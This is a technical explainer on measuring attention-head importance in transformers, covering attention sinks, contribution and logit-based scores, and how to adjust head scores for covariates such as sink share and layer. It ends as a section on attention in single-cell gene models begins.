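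For example, suppose vectors have only one dimension and a head attends to two tokens. A sink token gets an attention weight of 0.9 and has a projected value of −0.5, while a content token gets a weight of 0.1 and has a projected value of 10. The head's output is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 10 = 0.55.

| Token | Attention weight | Amount written | Share by length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
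| Sink | 0.90 | −0.45 | 31% | −0.82 |
| Content token | 0.10 | 1.00 | 69% | 1.82 |

The sink receives 90% of the attention weight but accounts for 31% of the total length of the weighted value vectors. Its contribution weight is negative because it reduces the head's output, which would have been 1 without it.

To test the measure, Cunningham and Cirone scored tokens by attention weight, by weight times length, by that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and by the absolute value of the contribution weight. They then set the projected value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a score is good, removing high-scoring tokens should raise perplexity a lot and removing low-scoring ones should raise it little. Contribution weights did best on both counts in four models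 of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and including direction brought the largest improvement. The test ranked tokens by absolute value, so it did not check whether the sign is informative.

In the main test, Cunningham and Cirone also exempted sinks from removal by leaving out any token whose vector was nearly parallel to the start token's. They reasoned that deleting sinks does disproportionate harm and would obscure which meaningful tokens matter. In an appendix, they allowed sinks to be removed. Ranking by attention weight then put the sinks first, and removing them made the models collapse immediately, while ranking by contribution weight led to a more gradual decline. They count this against attention weights. But their own test rates a measure as better when removing its top-ranked tokens does more harm, so attention weights did better here. The main result supports contribution weights as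 a measure of which content tokens matter, but it doesn't establish that sinks are unimportant.

The correction for sinks is large. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but supplied 14% of the output. (The paper gives identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one row may be a copying error. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 63% and 24%.) The attention a head gives to the sink is also a poor guide to the sink's contribution, since attention weights explained only 8% of the variance in the first token's contribution, compared with 45% for later tokens.

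Contribution weights can mislead when used to compare heads, because they are fractions of an output that may be tiny. If the sink's value in the example were −1.1, the output would be 0.01 and the content token's contribution weight would be 100. Ranking heads by contribution weight would therefore favour those that write almost nothing, as ranking by renormalised attention can.

Cunningham and Cirone also define a version that divides by the squared length of the whole layer's output instead of the single head's. This allows comparisons between heads, but it favours heads that write in the same direction as the rest of the layer. If a head's output is a tenth as long as the layer's and at right angles to everything the other heads write, its total contribution is 0.01, even if a later layer relies on that direction.

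### Whether a high sink share means an idle head

A head's output can be written as two parts,

$$o = \sigma\,\tilde v_s + (1-\sigma)\,w$$

where $\sigma$ is the weight on the sink, $\tilde v_s$ is the sink's projected value vector and $w$ is the average of the other tokens' vectors, using renormalised weights. If $\sigma$ is close to 1 and $\tilde v_s$ is short, the head writes little, so there is a good reason to expect heads with a high sink share to be idle.

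The single-head ablations in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* fit this expectation, since removing heads with a high sink share barely changed MMLU accuracy. But a low sink share was weak evidence that removing a head would lower accuracy. Removing low-share heads did so only occasionally, and in two of the three models, heads in the early layers had low sink shares but removing them made little difference.

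The preprint then removed many heads at once, starting with those that had the highest sink share. On multiple-choice tests, this *sink-aware pruning* at a ratio of 12.5% lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 0.648 to 0.641 in Gemma 3 4B and from 0.649 to 0.643 in Qwen3 4B. Pruning by the size of the weights or activations did more damage.

Results varied much more between models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model answers by writing out its working. At the same ratio, Gemma 3 12B kept 93% of its original score, but Qwen3 4B fell from 0.861 to 0.317. Many of the heads removed from Qwen3 were evidently contributing on these problems, at least as a group. One possible reason is that the preprint measured sink share on MMLU questions, where a head that helps only with written calculations could look inactive. Small errors may also build up over a long answer. Sink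 share was still the best of the three methods for choosing which heads to remove from Qwen3, as the other two reduced its score to 0.188 and 0.017.

*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, argues that high-sink heads are dormant rather than redundant. It studies BLOOM, a family of open language models in which 31 to 44% of heads give most of their attention to the first token. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, Schallon gave these "collapsed" heads new random query, key and value weights and set their output weights to zero, so that they wrote nothing at first. He then trained them while keeping the rest of the model fixed. After two rounds, the number of heads he classed as healthy had risen from 242 to 379 out of 384. Training the collapsed heads without first randomising their weights revived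 none of them.

A "healthy" head in this preprint is mainly one that gives no more than half of its attention to the first token. Schallon did not remove the revived heads to check whether the model had come to rely on them. After training on general web text, perplexity improved from 32.4 to 29.3 on unseen text from the same source, but worsened from 21.5 to 29.6 on 12 varied test prompts. The improvement might come from the extra training rather than from reviving collapsed heads, since retraining a further group of mostly healthy heads lowered perplexity on the training text even more.

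A retrained head has new weights, so its usefulness is weak evidence of what the original head did. Schallon accepts that removing collapsed heads does little harm, and disagrees with the pruning preprint mainly about whether the heads' capacity is worth recovering.

Cunningham and Cirone more directly challenge the idea that these heads are idle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sink's projected value vector is short but tends to point away from the vectors of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The other tokens' vectors have an average cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Small amounts of attention to many tokens therefore add up in a shared direction, and the sink's vector partly cancels the sum. If a head spreads the attention it doesn't give the sink evenly over many such tokens, and their vectors have equal length, the average of those vectors has a cosine of about −0.45 with the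 sink's, because averaging removes most of what differs between them.

A head's output can therefore be closest to zero when its sink share is high but below 1. In the two-token example, the output is $10 - 10.5\sigma$, which is zero when the sink receives 95.2% of the attention and −0.5 when it receives all of it. Vectors with thousands of entries rarely cancel completely, but Cunningham and Cirone found the same pattern in Llama, where the shortest outputs occurred at sink shares below 1.

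They then shrank the sink's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30, and perplexity rose steadily, so the model evidently depends on what the sink contributes. This is compatible with the ablation results because the experiment changed every head in those layers at once. If many heads write similar small corrections, the model may tolerate losing any one but not all of them.

### A test for sinks

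A large share of attention does not by itself make a token a sink in the usual sense. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) also checked whether the token's value vector was small. They studied one version of π0.5, a robot-control model that plans 50 actions at a time, on five simulated household tasks. Earlier researchers had called the model's first and last action tokens sinks.

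The two action tokens failed the test. Together they received 5.4% of the attention given to action tokens, when an even spread would have given them 4.0%, and their value vectors were of about average length. The start token fitted much better. In one early layer, it received 78% of the attention, while its value vector had a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.5 for image tokens and 6.2 for words.

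Even so, the start token affected the robot's behaviour. When Zheng and colleagues set its value vector to zero without changing the attention weights, the planned actions changed and successful attempts rose from 107 to 140 out of 250. In a second run, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. They do not know why success improved or claim that it would improve in other models. Replacing the vector with the start token's value from a different scene changed almost nothing, so the sink acts roughly like a constant that the model adds regardless of the scene.

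A token that failed the test was not necessarily important either. The value vectors of the first and last action tokens were of ordinary length, but setting them to zero changed the success rate by less than 3 percentage points. The test can identify tokens that resemble sinks, but measuring how much a model relies on them requires an intervention.

### What adjusting for sink share removes

If the sink's value vector is nearly constant, its effect on a head's output varies mainly with how much attention the sink receives. A head can then control how much it writes by shifting attention to or from the sink. This makes sink share a mediator of the kind described earlier, so adjusting for it would remove a real difference between heads.

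However, some differences in sink share may have little to do with what a head has learned to match. BLOOM uses a positional scheme called ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each match score that grows with the token's distance. The designers set how steep the penalty is for each head before training. In all four BLOOM models, collapsed heads were concentrated among the higher-numbered heads in each layer. Schallon attributes this to steep distance penalties, but his table gives those heads the mildest ones. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 0.39 for the last head in a layer of the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 70.71 for the first. A simpler explanation is that the first token is usually the most distant one, so only heads with mild penalties can give it much attention.

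In such a model, the distance penalty affects both a head's sink share and its ability to attend to distant targets. The penalty could therefore make sink share correlate with a discovery score even if neither influences the other. Adjusting for the penalty would be easier to justify than adjusting for sink share, since training cannot change the penalty.

To check whether a head's sink share is a mediator, an analyst could compare it at the same position in matched prompts with and without the target. If the share falls when the target is present, it is probably part of how the head responds. If it stays the same, it may be a fixed trait of the head, and adjusting for it would be less likely to remove real signal. This check would still miss heads that respond to a cue absent from the prompts.

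### Scoring what a head writes towards the answer

Contribution weights describe a head's whole output, which may have nothing to do with the behaviour a researcher is studying. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, instead measure how much a head's output favours the correct answer. They call the method LOCOS. For correct token $y$, the contribution from token $j$ is

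$$\phi_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,(u_y \cdot \tilde v_j)$$

where $u_y$ is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of $y$. This is how much the head would raise the logit of $y$ by attending to token $j$ if its output went straight to the end of the model.

They applied it to *retrieval heads*, which find information in a long text. An earlier score by Wu and colleagues counts a success when the token a head attends to most is in the relevant passage and is also the token the model generates. This score works for literal copying but misses heads that attend to one word and write another. In one example, a head has to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and push the model towards the name "Yuki", because the text links the person to the place.

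LOCOS sums $\phi$ over the passage that contains the answer, then subtracts the sum over the rest of the text, scaled to the passage's length. If the passage has 20 of a text's 2,000 tokens, the second sum is multiplied by about 0.01, so what the head writes from the sink has little direct influence on the score. Putting a large share of attention on the sink still tends to lower the score, because it leaves less attention for the passage.

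To test the scores, Gema and colleagues replaced the queries of the highest-ranked heads with an average query, so those queries could no longer control where the heads attended. The table gives the results for Qwen3 8B on NoLiMa, a test of non-literal retrieval. ROUGE-L measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

| How they chose the 50 heads | ROUGE-L after ablation |
|---|---|
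| No ablation | 0.401 |
| Token matching | 0.337 |
| Attention-only version of LOCOS | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402, however many heads were ablated. The attention-only version is an especially useful control because it makes the same comparison between the passage and the rest of the text, but uses attention weights in place of $\phi$. This version achieved more than half of the $\phi$-based score's advantage over token matching without measuring what heads write.

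Including the output helped in three of the six models tested and made little difference in two. In Gemma 3 27B, it made the selection worse. Ablating the 20 heads selected with LOCOS left ROUGE-L at 0.369, compared with 0.118 for the 20 selected with the attention-only version. LOCOS was more consistent overall, but attention to the right passage was already a strong guide in several models.

The heads that LOCOS selects also seem to be fairly specific to retrieval. After the same ablation, Qwen3 8B performed about as well as before on arithmetic and on facts it had learned in training. But its accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts from a text. Ablating random heads changed the result by no more than 0.05.

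This test may be circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the correct answer's logit, and disrupting them might lower it even if they retrieve nothing. Gema and colleagues therefore ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as supporting the answer from outside the relevant passage, and performance barely changed. But a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit from inside the passage. With a 20-token passage in a 2,000-token text, lowering the logit by 1 from inside the passage has the same effect on the score as raising it by 99 from elsewhere. Many of the lowest-ranked heads may therefore lower the answer's logit, and ablating those would probably not hurt performance. A better control would be to ablate heads shown to raise the correct answer's logit from outside the passage.

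### Whether later layers use the output

LOCOS treats a head's output as if it reached the end of the model unchanged. But later heads and MLPs take the residual stream as input, so a head can affect the answer by supplying information that another component turns into the right word, even though the head's own output may not resemble the answer. The assumption is more accurate for heads near the end of the model, and LOCOS scores tend to be highest in late layers, although Gema and colleagues found a similar concentration with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another.

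The two methods agreed much less about individual heads, sharing only two of their top ten in Qwen3 8B and three in Gemma 3 12B. Gema and colleagues conclude that the heads LOCOS selects matter as a group, but that their scores do not establish that each head is important by itself.

Attention sinks depend on signals that such a score would mostly miss. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the directions in Llama 2's residual stream that have the least direct effect on the logits. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early MLP writes a very large vector into the first token's residual stream, almost entirely along these directions, so its product with $u_y$ would be small for nearly any word.

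Removing the least visible 5% of directions from the first token's residual stream nevertheless sharply increased the model's prediction loss. The loss did not jump when Cancedda instead swapped these parts of the residual stream between different texts, which left the first token unchanged. He concluded that these directions mainly serve to make the attention sink work. When they were preserved, removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

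Later layers can also erase what earlier ones wrote. The large vector remains in the first token's residual stream through most of the model, until the last few layers cancel it and write a prediction for the next word. Measuring the vector's length and direction when the early MLP writes it does not show how later heads use it or whether later layers remove it. To find out, a researcher has to change the vector and rerun the rest of the model.

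## Adjusting head scores for covariates

A researcher who has scores and covariates for hundreds of heads can estimate how much of a score the covariates account for, without having to change the model and rerun it for each head. This can show that a score mostly reflects sink share or layer, but only if the researcher chooses suitable covariates and measures them well.

### Residualisation step by step

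Residualisation means predicting a score from covariates and keeping only the part the prediction leaves over, called the *residual*. To find out whether a discovery score predicts ablation effects better than the covariates alone do, a researcher would:

1. Choose the covariates before seeing any results. There are 32 ways to include or leave out five covariates, and one of them may well give the hoped-for answer by chance.
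2. Fit a regression that predicts each head's score from the covariates, then subtract the prediction from the actual score.
3. Do the same for each head's ablation effect.
4. Correlate the two sets of residuals across heads.

The result is the *partial correlation*. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses this procedure to study steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. It treats each dataset-layer pair as one observation and removes differences between layers from both steerability and a measure that might predict it. For the rank-based version, it converts the values to ranks before fitting the regressions.

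Several covariates belong in the same regression. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this with three controls. Removing covariates one at a time can leave some of their influence behind. For example, suppose sink share rises with depth, and a researcher first removes layer from the score and then regresses the remainder on sink share. The part of sink share that varies with layer is unrelated to that remainder, so the regression underestimates the slope and removes too little of sink share's influence.

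A regression can also remove too much. With 14 covariates and 144 heads, it will explain about 10% of the variance in pure noise, and a more flexible method could reproduce nearly every score, leaving almost no residual. *Cross-fitting* prevents this by dividing the heads into, say, five groups and predicting the scores in each group from a model fitted to the other four, so that no head's score helps to predict itself. Heads in the same layer may resemble each other, so it is safer to put all of a layer's heads in the same group. The model then has to predict scores for layers it was not fitted to, so it needs a smooth function of depth instead of a separate adjustment for each layer.

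It also helps to measure sink share on one half of the texts and the discovery score on the other. Otherwise, a few odd texts that push a head's attention to the first token will raise its sink share and lower its score, making noise look like a relationship between the two.

### A worked example

With a single covariate, there is no need to calculate residuals. If $S$ is the score, $E$ the ablation effect and $Z$ the sink share, the partial correlation is

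$$r_{SE\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{SE} - r_{SZ}\,r_{EZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SZ}^2)(1-r_{EZ}^2)}}$$

Suppose score and effect correlate at 0.5 across heads, while sink share correlates at −0.7 with the score and −0.6 with the effect. Sink share alone would produce a correlation of 0.42 between score and effect. Subtracting this from 0.5 and dividing by $\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.64}$ gives a partial correlation of 0.14. The score accounted for 25% of the variance in ablation effects before adjustment, but accounts for only 2% of the variance that sink share leaves unexplained. With 144 independent heads, the 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation would run from about −0.02 to 0.30, so there may be no relationship left.

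Multiple regression gives the same answer. If a researcher fits $E = a + bS + cZ$, the *Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem* says that $b$ equals the slope from regressing the residuals of $E$ on the residuals of $S$. This holds because $S$ is the sum of a part that $Z$ predicts and a residual. The predicted part is a constant plus a multiple of $Z$, so the terms $a$ and $cZ$ can absorb it. The residual is uncorrelated with $Z$, so its slope is the same whether or not $Z$ is in the regression. In the example, with all variables standardised, $b$ is $0.08/0.51 = 0.16$. Multiplying by the ratio of the residuals' standard deviations, $\sqrt{0.51/0.64}$, gives the partial correlation of 0.14.

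Researchers sometimes need to residualise only the score, for instance to make a new ranking of heads. This still gives the right slope, although the correlation with the unadjusted effect is 0.11 instead of 0.14. Residualising only the effect would give a slope of 0.08, about half the correct value.

### Noise in the covariate

Noise in a discovery score usually weakens its correlation with the outcome, but noise in a covariate can strengthen the adjusted correlation because the adjustment then removes only part of the confounding.

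The *reliability* of a measurement is the fraction of its variance that reflects real differences. If sink share has a reliability of 0.7, its correlations with the score and the effect are multiplied by $\sqrt{0.7}$, going from −0.7 and −0.6 to −0.59 and −0.50. The formula then gives a partial correlation of 0.29, about twice the true value of 0.14.

The same noise can produce a false relationship. If score and effect were linked only through sink share, they would correlate at 0.42 and the true partial correlation would be zero, but the estimate would be 0.18. With 144 heads, that estimate would be statistically significant, since the threshold is about 0.16, and adding more heads would only make the false result look more certain.

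A researcher who knows the reliability can correct for it by dividing the two shrunken correlations by its square root before applying the formula. However, the correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed reliability. Assuming 0.6 when it is really 0.7 would give a partial correlation of 0.02.

For sink share, the number of texts may matter less than the kind of text. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, measured sink share in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In compressed versions of the models, between 8 and 32 long texts identified the top tenth of heads by sink share about as consistently as hundreds of texts from the same source. Changing the source made a much larger difference. In the uncompressed Qwen2.5 1.5B, only 18 of the top 34 heads on web text were also in the top 34 on question-answering documents. The overlap was 24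 of 34 in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 47 of 52 in Llama 3.2 1B. A researcher could therefore measure sink share precisely and still have a poor covariate if the texts differ from those used for the discovery score.

Chen and colleagues also compared each model with its compressed copy. Across all heads, the two rankings by sink share correlated at 0.98 or more, but within one late layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B the correlation was only 0.03. Large differences between layers masked this disagreement in the overall correlation. A regression that also adjusts for layer uses only the differences in sink share within layers, so a covariate that looks reliable across the whole model may be much less reliable in that regression.

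Some confounders have no direct measure. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models that represent sentence structure clearly do better on grammar tests. They suspected that the general quality of a model's internal representations affected both, so they adjusted for it with a *control probe*, a small model trained to read information unrelated to sentence structure from the same representations. Across 32 models, adding the control probe reduced the coefficient for sentence structure from 0.133 to 0.109, and neither value differed reliably from zero. The control probe strongly predicted accuracy on one grammar task. A similar check would be useful for heads. If attention to an unrelated word predicts ablation effects as well as attention to the target does, the discovery score probably reflects something more general.

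### What researchers have adjusted for

No published study appears to have residualised language-model head scores on sink share, but researchers have made similar adjustments in models of gene activity. In one test, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* adjusted for how similarly pairs of genes are expressed. The share of attention's signal that remained ranged from 97% to almost none, depending on the reference database.

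The closest example in language models is a preprint by Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, which adjusts head scores for layer and attention entropy. They wanted to find heads whose attention hardly changes from text to text, so that they could replace that attention with a fixed pattern and save computation. They scored each head by how much its attention weights varied across inputs, mainly in 124-million-parameter models they had trained themselves.

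Li and colleagues note that this score also depends on how concentrated a head's attention is. A head that spreads its attention thinly has small weights everywhere, so they cannot vary much. The low-variance heads they selected had more diffuse attention than others in the same layers, with an average normalised entropy of 0.84 compared with 0.68. After adjusting for layer and entropy, the score still had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the immediate damage from replacing a head's attention, so these two factors do not fully explain the relationship.

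Adjusting for entropy does not account for sink share, because a head's entropy can be equally low whether it attends mostly to the sink or to a useful target. The best score can also depend on the outcome being measured. Li and colleagues found that choosing heads by attention variance gave better models after further training, although a different score better predicted how much replacing a single head immediately harmed the model.

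Depth might also explain correlations between head scores reported in other studies. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B on a task of completing abstract patterns such as AAABAAA. Heads that attended to repeated items also tended to represent the abstract pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.45, and the top heads of both kinds were in overlapping layers. This suggested that the repetition heads might supply the information that the later heads represent. But when Pinier and colleagues removed 130 repetition heads, accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points, and a classifier could still identify the pattern from the later heads' outputs with 100% accuracy. Depth is one possible explanation for the original correlation, and an easy test would be to check whether the correlation holds within layers.

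### Matching and working within layers

*Stratifying* by layer means calculating the correlation within each layer and then averaging the results. This requires no assumption about how scores change with depth, but each layer has few heads. In a layer of 12 heads, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) correlates the stability of heads with their ablation effects layer by layer, and the correlations are small and noisy. With 12 layers of 12 heads, averaging across layers reduces the standard error from about 0.33 to 0.10, provided that the relationship is similar in every layer.

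A simpler method, one of two options in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025), divides each head's score by the total for its layer. This can promote heads from layers where every head scores low. If three heads in one layer score 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, the last gets an adjusted score of 0.50. In a layer with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the best head gets only 0.40, although its raw score is 20 times as high.

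*Matching* pairs each selected head with an unselected head that is in the same layer and has a similar sink share, then compares their ablation effects. It does not assume a straight-line relationship between sink share and ablation effect, and it makes it obvious when a selected head has no comparable head. For example, if every selected head has a low sink share and every other head in the layer has a high one, no pairs exist, whereas a regression would still produce an answer by extrapolating.

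Li and colleagues used a version of matching to check their selection of low-variance heads. They replaced the attention of a quarter of all heads, chosen at random but with the same number in each layer as in their selection. Perplexity rose nearly twice as much as when they replaced the low-variance heads, so the benefit did not come only from selecting the right layers. Repeating the random draw many times, as *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* does, gives a range of effects to compare with that of the selected heads.

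### Subtracting a baseline behaviour

If a simple behaviour might explain a head's score, a researcher can measure that behaviour and subtract it. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did this for heads that might help a model work out which meaning of a word applies. In "She liked the marinated lamb", the clue "marinated" shows that the lamb is food. They measured how much attention each head gave from the ambiguous noun to the clue. In Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, one head in layer 3 gave the clue 0.76 of its attention on average.

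The clue was always the word immediately before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous token regardless of its meaning would also score highly. Rivière and Trott therefore calculated each head's average attention from every token to the one before it, and subtracted this baseline from its attention to the clue. The layer 3 head attended to the clue significantly more than its baseline. In the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, 11 heads did.

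Rivière and Trott then inserted extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The layer 3 head now attended mainly to "of", so it had been attending by position. One likely reason it passed the subtraction test is that the baseline averaged over all kinds of tokens. A previous-token head may attend more strongly to the word before a noun than to the word before a typical token. A closer baseline would use unambiguous nouns in the same position, such as "pork" in "marinated pork". They suggest this comparison for future work.

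Late in training, ablating the head impaired the model's ability to separate meanings. The head therefore contributed to performance on the original sentences, where the previous word was always the clue, but it would be wrong to call it a head for resolving ambiguity in general.

Subtracting raw attention weights also leaves in the effect of the sink. Suppose two heads each give 60% of their attention outside the sink to the target and 30% to the baseline token. If the sink share is 0.90 in the first head and 0.20 in the second, the differences in raw weight are 0.03 and 0.24. The second head looks eight times as selective, although both prefer the target by the same ratio. Subtracting logarithms removes this effect, because the target's weight is twice the baseline's in both heads. This works only if the sink share within each head is the same when the target and baseline weights are measured.

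*Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) uses this approach in models that process images. For each head, it compares the logarithm of an image token's share of attention under the actual question with the same logarithm under a reference prompt. If a sink adds the same amount to a token's match score under both prompts, the amount cancels out and does not affect how the head ranks the tokens. The amount no longer cancels out if a researcher averages attention over heads before taking logarithms, because it can differ between heads.

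Regression can make a similar comparison within a single head. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) regresses the weight a head gives each example in a prompt on the example's score, position and similarity. This helps describe what the head follows, but does not make results comparable across heads.

### Adjusting for the wrong variable

All these methods can remove real signal if the covariate is a mediator. The mathematics of attention makes this a particular concern with sink share. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* describes the attention left after the sink, $1-\sigma$, as an implicit gate on the head's output. Using the notation from earlier, with $s_0$ for the sink's match score, the gate is

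$$1-\sigma = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_0-L}}, \qquad L = \ln\sum_{j\neq 0} e^{s_j}$$

where the sum covers all tokens except the sink. A strong match with the target increases $L$ and opens the gate. For example, if the sink has a match score of 5 and 20 other tokens have scores of 0, the sink share is 0.88. If one of the 20 is a target with a score of 6, the sink share falls to 0.26. Adjusting for the sink share on such prompts would remove part of the very response the score is meant to capture.

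Measuring sink share on texts without the target avoids this problem, but those texts may differ from the ones that produced the score, and adjusting for a poorly measured covariate does not fully remove confounding. Neither option is clearly better. A researcher who cannot tell whether sink share is a confounder or a mediator should report both the unadjusted and adjusted correlations, which are 0.5 and 0.14 in the worked example. The adjusted figure is the relevant one if sink share is purely a confounder, and the unadjusted figure is relevant if it is purely a mediator.

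Layer is a safer covariate in this respect. The architecture determines a head's layer before training starts, so the head's attention and importance can't influence its layer. Covariates calculated from the model's answer, such as the gradient of the loss at the head's output, are at the other extreme. They partly measure the outcome, so adjusting for them removes some of what the score is supposed to predict. Adjusting for a collider can also create a correlation where none existed, as in the earlier example of filtering out sink heads.

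### When a straight line fits badly

Ordinary residualisation assumes that the score is linear in sink share. In BLOOM, Schallon found that most heads had a sink share either near 0 or above 0.8, with very few in between. A straight line fitted to such data mostly captures the difference between the two clusters. It barely reflects differences within the upper cluster, where the attention left for other tokens can vary tenfold.

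Regressing scores on sink share can also leave their spread uncorrected. Suppose heads give the target between 20% and 60% of the attention that doesn't go to the sink. Among heads with a sink share of 0.20, raw target attention will range from 0.16 to 0.48. Among those with a sink share of 0.95, it will range from 0.01 to 0.03. Even if the regression predicts the average perfectly at both levels, the largest residual will be 0.16 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. Low-sink heads will therefore fill both the top and the bottom of the adjusted ranking, and sink share will still largely determine which heads a researcher selects.

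The spread of ablation effects can also differ between groups of heads. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, the effects varied much more among low-sink heads than among high-sink heads. The correlation between residuals then depends mostly on the low-sink heads, and standard significance tests become unreliable because they assume equal spread.

Taking logarithms deals with much of this, since the log of the raw score is $\log(1-\sigma) + \log r$, where $\sigma$ is the sink share and $r$ is the renormalised attention. If $r$ is unrelated to sink share, regressing the log score on $\log(1-\sigma)$ gives a slope of 1, and the residuals rank heads exactly as renormalisation does. The two methods differ if heads with low sink shares are also more selective for the target. Renormalisation keeps this difference in selectivity, while residualisation attributes it to sink share and removes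 it. Both methods remain unstable for heads with almost no attention outside the sink.

### Heads that are not independent

Significance tests usually treat each head as an independent observation, but many models share parameters between heads. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, each layer has 14 heads that compute their own queries, but each group of seven shares one set of keys and values. If residuals within a group correlate at 0.3, the model's 336 heads provide about as much information as 120 independent ones. Resampling whole groups or layers instead of single heads gives a more accurate confidence interval.

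Neighbouring layers can also resemble each other. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tests whether a score for each layer predicts the effect of steering there. The rank correlation was 0.78, and none of 10,000 random shuffles of the steering effects among layers produced one as high. After adjusting for layer number, the correlation was 0.51. The paper acknowledges that shuffling destroys the similarity between neighbouring layers, and relies on the partial correlation to deal with this. But adjusting for layer number removes only a steady trend, so neighbouring layers may still have similar residuals. Shifting the whole sequence of effects by a random number of layers would preserve most of that similarity and provide a stricter test.

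### A head in Gemma 4 31B

Regression and matching can appear to give conflicting results for the same head. In *Borrowed Geometry*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, Bektursun (2026) took one layer of Gemma 4 31B, kept its text-trained weights fixed, and trained small networks around it to perform a simulated robot task with cubes. Bektursun selected head 28 because it attended strongly to matching words in English text and because removing it harmed performance on a bit-copying task.

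Removing head 28 lowered the robot's success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%. Removing head 5, a control from the same layer that paid little attention to matching words, lowered it to 46.7%. The selected head therefore had 3.2 times the effect of the control.

Bektursun then considered whether head 28 mattered only because it had large output weights, which let a head write more to the residual stream. The three heads closest to it in output-projection norm, a measure of the size of those weights, lowered success by an average of 45.6 percentage points. Against these controls, the advantage of head 28 shrank to 1.2 times. Yet the abstract reports that the head's rank did not change after regression on the same norm. (The preprint gives no table for that regression.)

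| Head | Role in the comparison | Fall in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Matched on norm | 60.0 |
| 0 | None | 56.7 |
| 25 | Matched on norm | 56.7 |
| 28 | Selected head | 53.3 |
| 22 | Matched on norm | About 20 |
| 5 | Original control | 16.7 |

(The figure for head 22 follows from the average for the three matched heads.)

Both results can hold because the rank depends on how many of the other 31 heads have a larger effect, while the ratio depends on the size of the effect in a few chosen controls. Heads 18 and 25 have nearly the same norm as head 28, so a regression on norm adjusts all three by nearly the same amount. Both had larger effects than head 28 before the adjustment and still do afterwards, so its rank can remain fourth. As controls, the same two heads bring the ratio down to 1.2.

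The adjustment was also unlikely to change the heads' scores much. In a regression on all 32 heads, the norm and three other properties together explained only 15% of the variance in ablation effects, and the norm was not significant (p = 0.75). The matched comparison does not establish that the norm explains head 28's effect either, because one of the three matched heads had a much smaller effect than the others. It mainly shows that comparing head 28 with head 5 exaggerated head 28's advantage. Ablating the average head in the layer lowered success by 25.9 points, so head 28's effect was about 2.1 times the average.

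Even the rank is imprecise, because each test used 30 episodes and first and fourth place differ by only two successful episodes. When Bektursun retrained the robot controller with five random seeds, head 28's advantage over head 5 averaged a factor of 1.8, and the original factor of 3.2 was the highest of the five.

The score that selected head 28 did not predict which heads in its layer mattered most. Heads that attended more to matching words tended to have smaller ablation effects on the robot task (rank correlation of magnitude 0.37). Bektursun therefore limits the claim about the score to a group of six layers, in which four high-scoring heads were also among the most important for simple non-language tasks. All four were in two neighbouring layers, but the significance test shuffled scores across all six. Shuffling scores only within each layer would test whether differences between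 layers explain the overlap.

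## Attention scores read as gene regulation

Biologists also use attention scores to infer which genes control which others. They can check these scores against experiments on living cells, which makes it easier to see how much of a score comes from covariates. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, a February 2026 preprint by Ihor Kendiukhov, reports 37 analyses of two transformers trained on gene activity. Most of the analyses score pairs of genes instead of heads, but these scores can be confounded in much the same way.

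The data come from single-cell sequencing, which measures how active (or *expressed*) each of thousands of genes is in an individual cell. The models treat genes as tokens. scGPT takes each gene with its expression value and learns to predict hidden values. Geneformer takes a list of the cell's genes, ordered from most to least expressed, and learns to predict hidden entries. Most of the tests use a 316-million-parameter version of Geneformer with 18 layers, each with 18 attention heads.

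Genes regulate one another largely through *transcription factors*, proteins that raise or lower the expression of particular target genes. A map of regulation is therefore a list of gene pairs, and attention weights provide a number for every pair. As Kendiukhov explains in the post *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, the idea is that if a model has learned that gene A regulates gene B, the attention weight between them should be high. The papers that introduced scGPT and Geneformer both promoted this use.

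### How expression can look like regulation

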